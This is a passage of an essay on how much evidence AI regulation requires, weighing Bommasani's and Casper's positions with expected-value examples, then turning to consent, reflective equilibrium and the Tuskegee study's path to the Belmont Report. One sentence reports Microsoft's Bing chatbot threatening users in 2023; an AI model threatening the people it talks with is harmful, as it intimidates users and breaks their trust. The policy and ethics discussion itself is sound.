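Often nobody has a good estimate of e or p, and people argue instead about who should bear the burden of proof. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy" on AI. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep the existing rules until people understand the risks that AI adds to those of other computer systems.

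*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

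They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

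The decision rule supports part of this argument. If a disaster would cause a loss of 5,000, a register that costs 0.1 a year is worth having if it lowers the yearly probability of disaster by more than 0.002 percentage points. A moratorium that costs 100 a year would have to lower it by more than 2 percentage points, which is impossible if the yearly risk is only 1 percent. The evidence needed therefore depends on the cost of the measure. The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since Bommasani's group asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policies.

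They could still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible". But the 1962 drug law was also meant to produce evidence, and it was burdensome. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968. The important difference is that drug companies needed permission to sell, whereas most of the 15 proposals only require developers to report. The burden of these proposals would stay small only if governments did not turn the reports into an approval system.

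The example can also be used to calculate the value of better information. Suppose that inspection costs 10 a year and is equally likely to remove 10 percent or 50 percent of the risk. Adopting it without knowing which is true yields an average net benefit of 5 a year (half of −5 plus half of 15). A government that knew would adopt inspection only in the good case, which raises the average to 7.5. The information is therefore worth 2.5 a year, but waiting a year for it without inspecting loses 5. In this case it would be better to start inspecting, study the results and stop if they are poor.

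That plan works only if the government is willing to stop. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that governments need not choose between acting now and waiting, because they can revise rules as they learn. They admit that rules tend to persist even when new evidence supports changing them. If inspection would be hard to repeal, the government has a reason to want better evidence before starting it.

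Casper and colleagues also use history to cast doubt on demands for evidence. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance shows that people can use the same words to delay a needed law, but honest people with weak evidence would use them too. A more useful test is whether someone who wants more evidence says what would be enough and supports rules that would help collect it.

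### What the rule leaves out

A certain loss of 50 and a 1 percent chance of losing 5,000 have the same expected loss, but a government could reasonably pay more to avoid the second if it could never recover from losing 5,000. It also has a reason to prefer decisions it can reverse, since it can lift a delay next year but cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Irreversibility does not always favour caution, though, because delay can also cause permanent harm, as when patients die waiting for a medicine.

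The rule also leaves out who gains and who loses. Expensive testing is especially hard on people with rare diseases, because a company may never recover its costs from so few buyers. A policy can satisfy the rule overall even if the same small group loses every time.

People also disagree about who should choose the weights. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna wanted doctors to weigh a drug's risks for each patient, instead of an agency deciding for everyone. This makes sense for a dying patient who would accept a dangerous treatment, but not for a risk that falls on strangers, as many of AI's risks do. Seidman thinks Congress, not the agency, should settle the main questions of drug policy.

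Finally, the rule does not account for consent. Under the rule, doctors should secretly leave 400 sick people untreated if doing so would save 4,000 lives, but most people would say that this calculation is incomplete.

### How history can change values

Philosophers usually handle such conflicts through reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from considered judgements, the moral judgements people make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that fit these judgements, and revise either the principles or the judgements until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which mostly makes people's existing judgements consistent, from a wide one, which also considers rival principles, the arguments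 for them, and relevant facts and theories.

In the wide version, history can change people's values without breaking Hume's law. Someone whose principle is to maximise total benefit might read about a real experiment on people who had not consented, judge that it wronged them, and add a ban on such experiments. The revised principle rests partly on that moral judgement, so it does not follow from the facts alone. An invented case could have prompted the same judgement, but a real one can also show how decent-seeming people came to accept the practice.

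Critics object that people who begin with prejudices may only make those prejudices consistent with each other. Defenders reply that the wide method exposes the prejudices to facts and opposing arguments. This reply is only partly convincing, because someone can keep a prejudice by rejecting the facts. But many prejudices depend on factual beliefs, and the factual beliefs that supported the Tuskegee syphilis study were false.

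### From Tuskegee to the Belmont Report

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, along with 200 uninfected men. The doctors told the infected men that they were getting treatment for "bad blood", and presented a painful diagnostic spinal tap as a special treatment. The study was supposed to last six months but went on for forty years. During the Second World War, the researchers got the local draft board to exempt men in the study from the treatment the army required. The study did not give the men penicillin even after the drug became widely available in the early 1950s. Brandt (1978), in *Racism and Research*, reports that at least 28 of the infected men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of advanced syphilis.

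The government stopped the study in 1972, after newspapers reported it. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, which required review boards for research on people and set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to identify the ethical principles underlying such research. The commission's *The Belmont Report* (1979) named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice these call for informed consent, an assessment of risks and benefits, and a fair choice of subjects.

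The scandal may have created the duty to obtain consent. *Revisiting Respect for Persons in Genomic Research* says that the duty "emerged in response to" abuses in twentieth-century research, and there is some evidence for this view. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out that the Tuskegee researchers published their findings in medical journals, and for decades the profession let them continue.

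But the norm of informed consent was much older than the scandal. *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form* traces it to two American court cases of 1905 about patients' control over their treatment. In 1947, after the trials of Nazi doctors, the Nuremberg Code required consent for experiments. The 1962 drug law led to consent rules for tests of new drugs. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher exposed many published studies that had ignored such standards, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*. The Belmont Report (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979) describes its principles as among those "generally accepted in our cultural tradition".

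The duty to treat the sick also predated the study. Brandt found that every major textbook on syphilis in 1932 recommended treating it even in its latent stage. The researchers made an exception for these men because they believed that Black people would not seek treatment and that syphilis was almost a different disease in them. The men were eager for treatment from the start, which contradicted the first belief, yet the researchers used that eagerness to recruit them.

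In its *Report on Charge I* (1973), the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel admitted that it was judging "a different age with different social standards", but still found the study "ethically unjustified in 1932". That verdict is right only if the duty already applied in 1932, whether or not most doctors accepted it. If the scandal had created the duty, doctors would not have owed it to the men when the study began, which is very hard to believe. The standards of the time are more relevant to how much to blame each doctor.

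Tuskegee therefore mainly exposed the breach of a norm that many people already held. But it also showed that doctors could not be relied on to apply that norm to poor Black men, which was a reason to require outside review. And it made it harder to ignore whether research subjects were chosen fairly, which may have changed people's values on that point as well as their laws.
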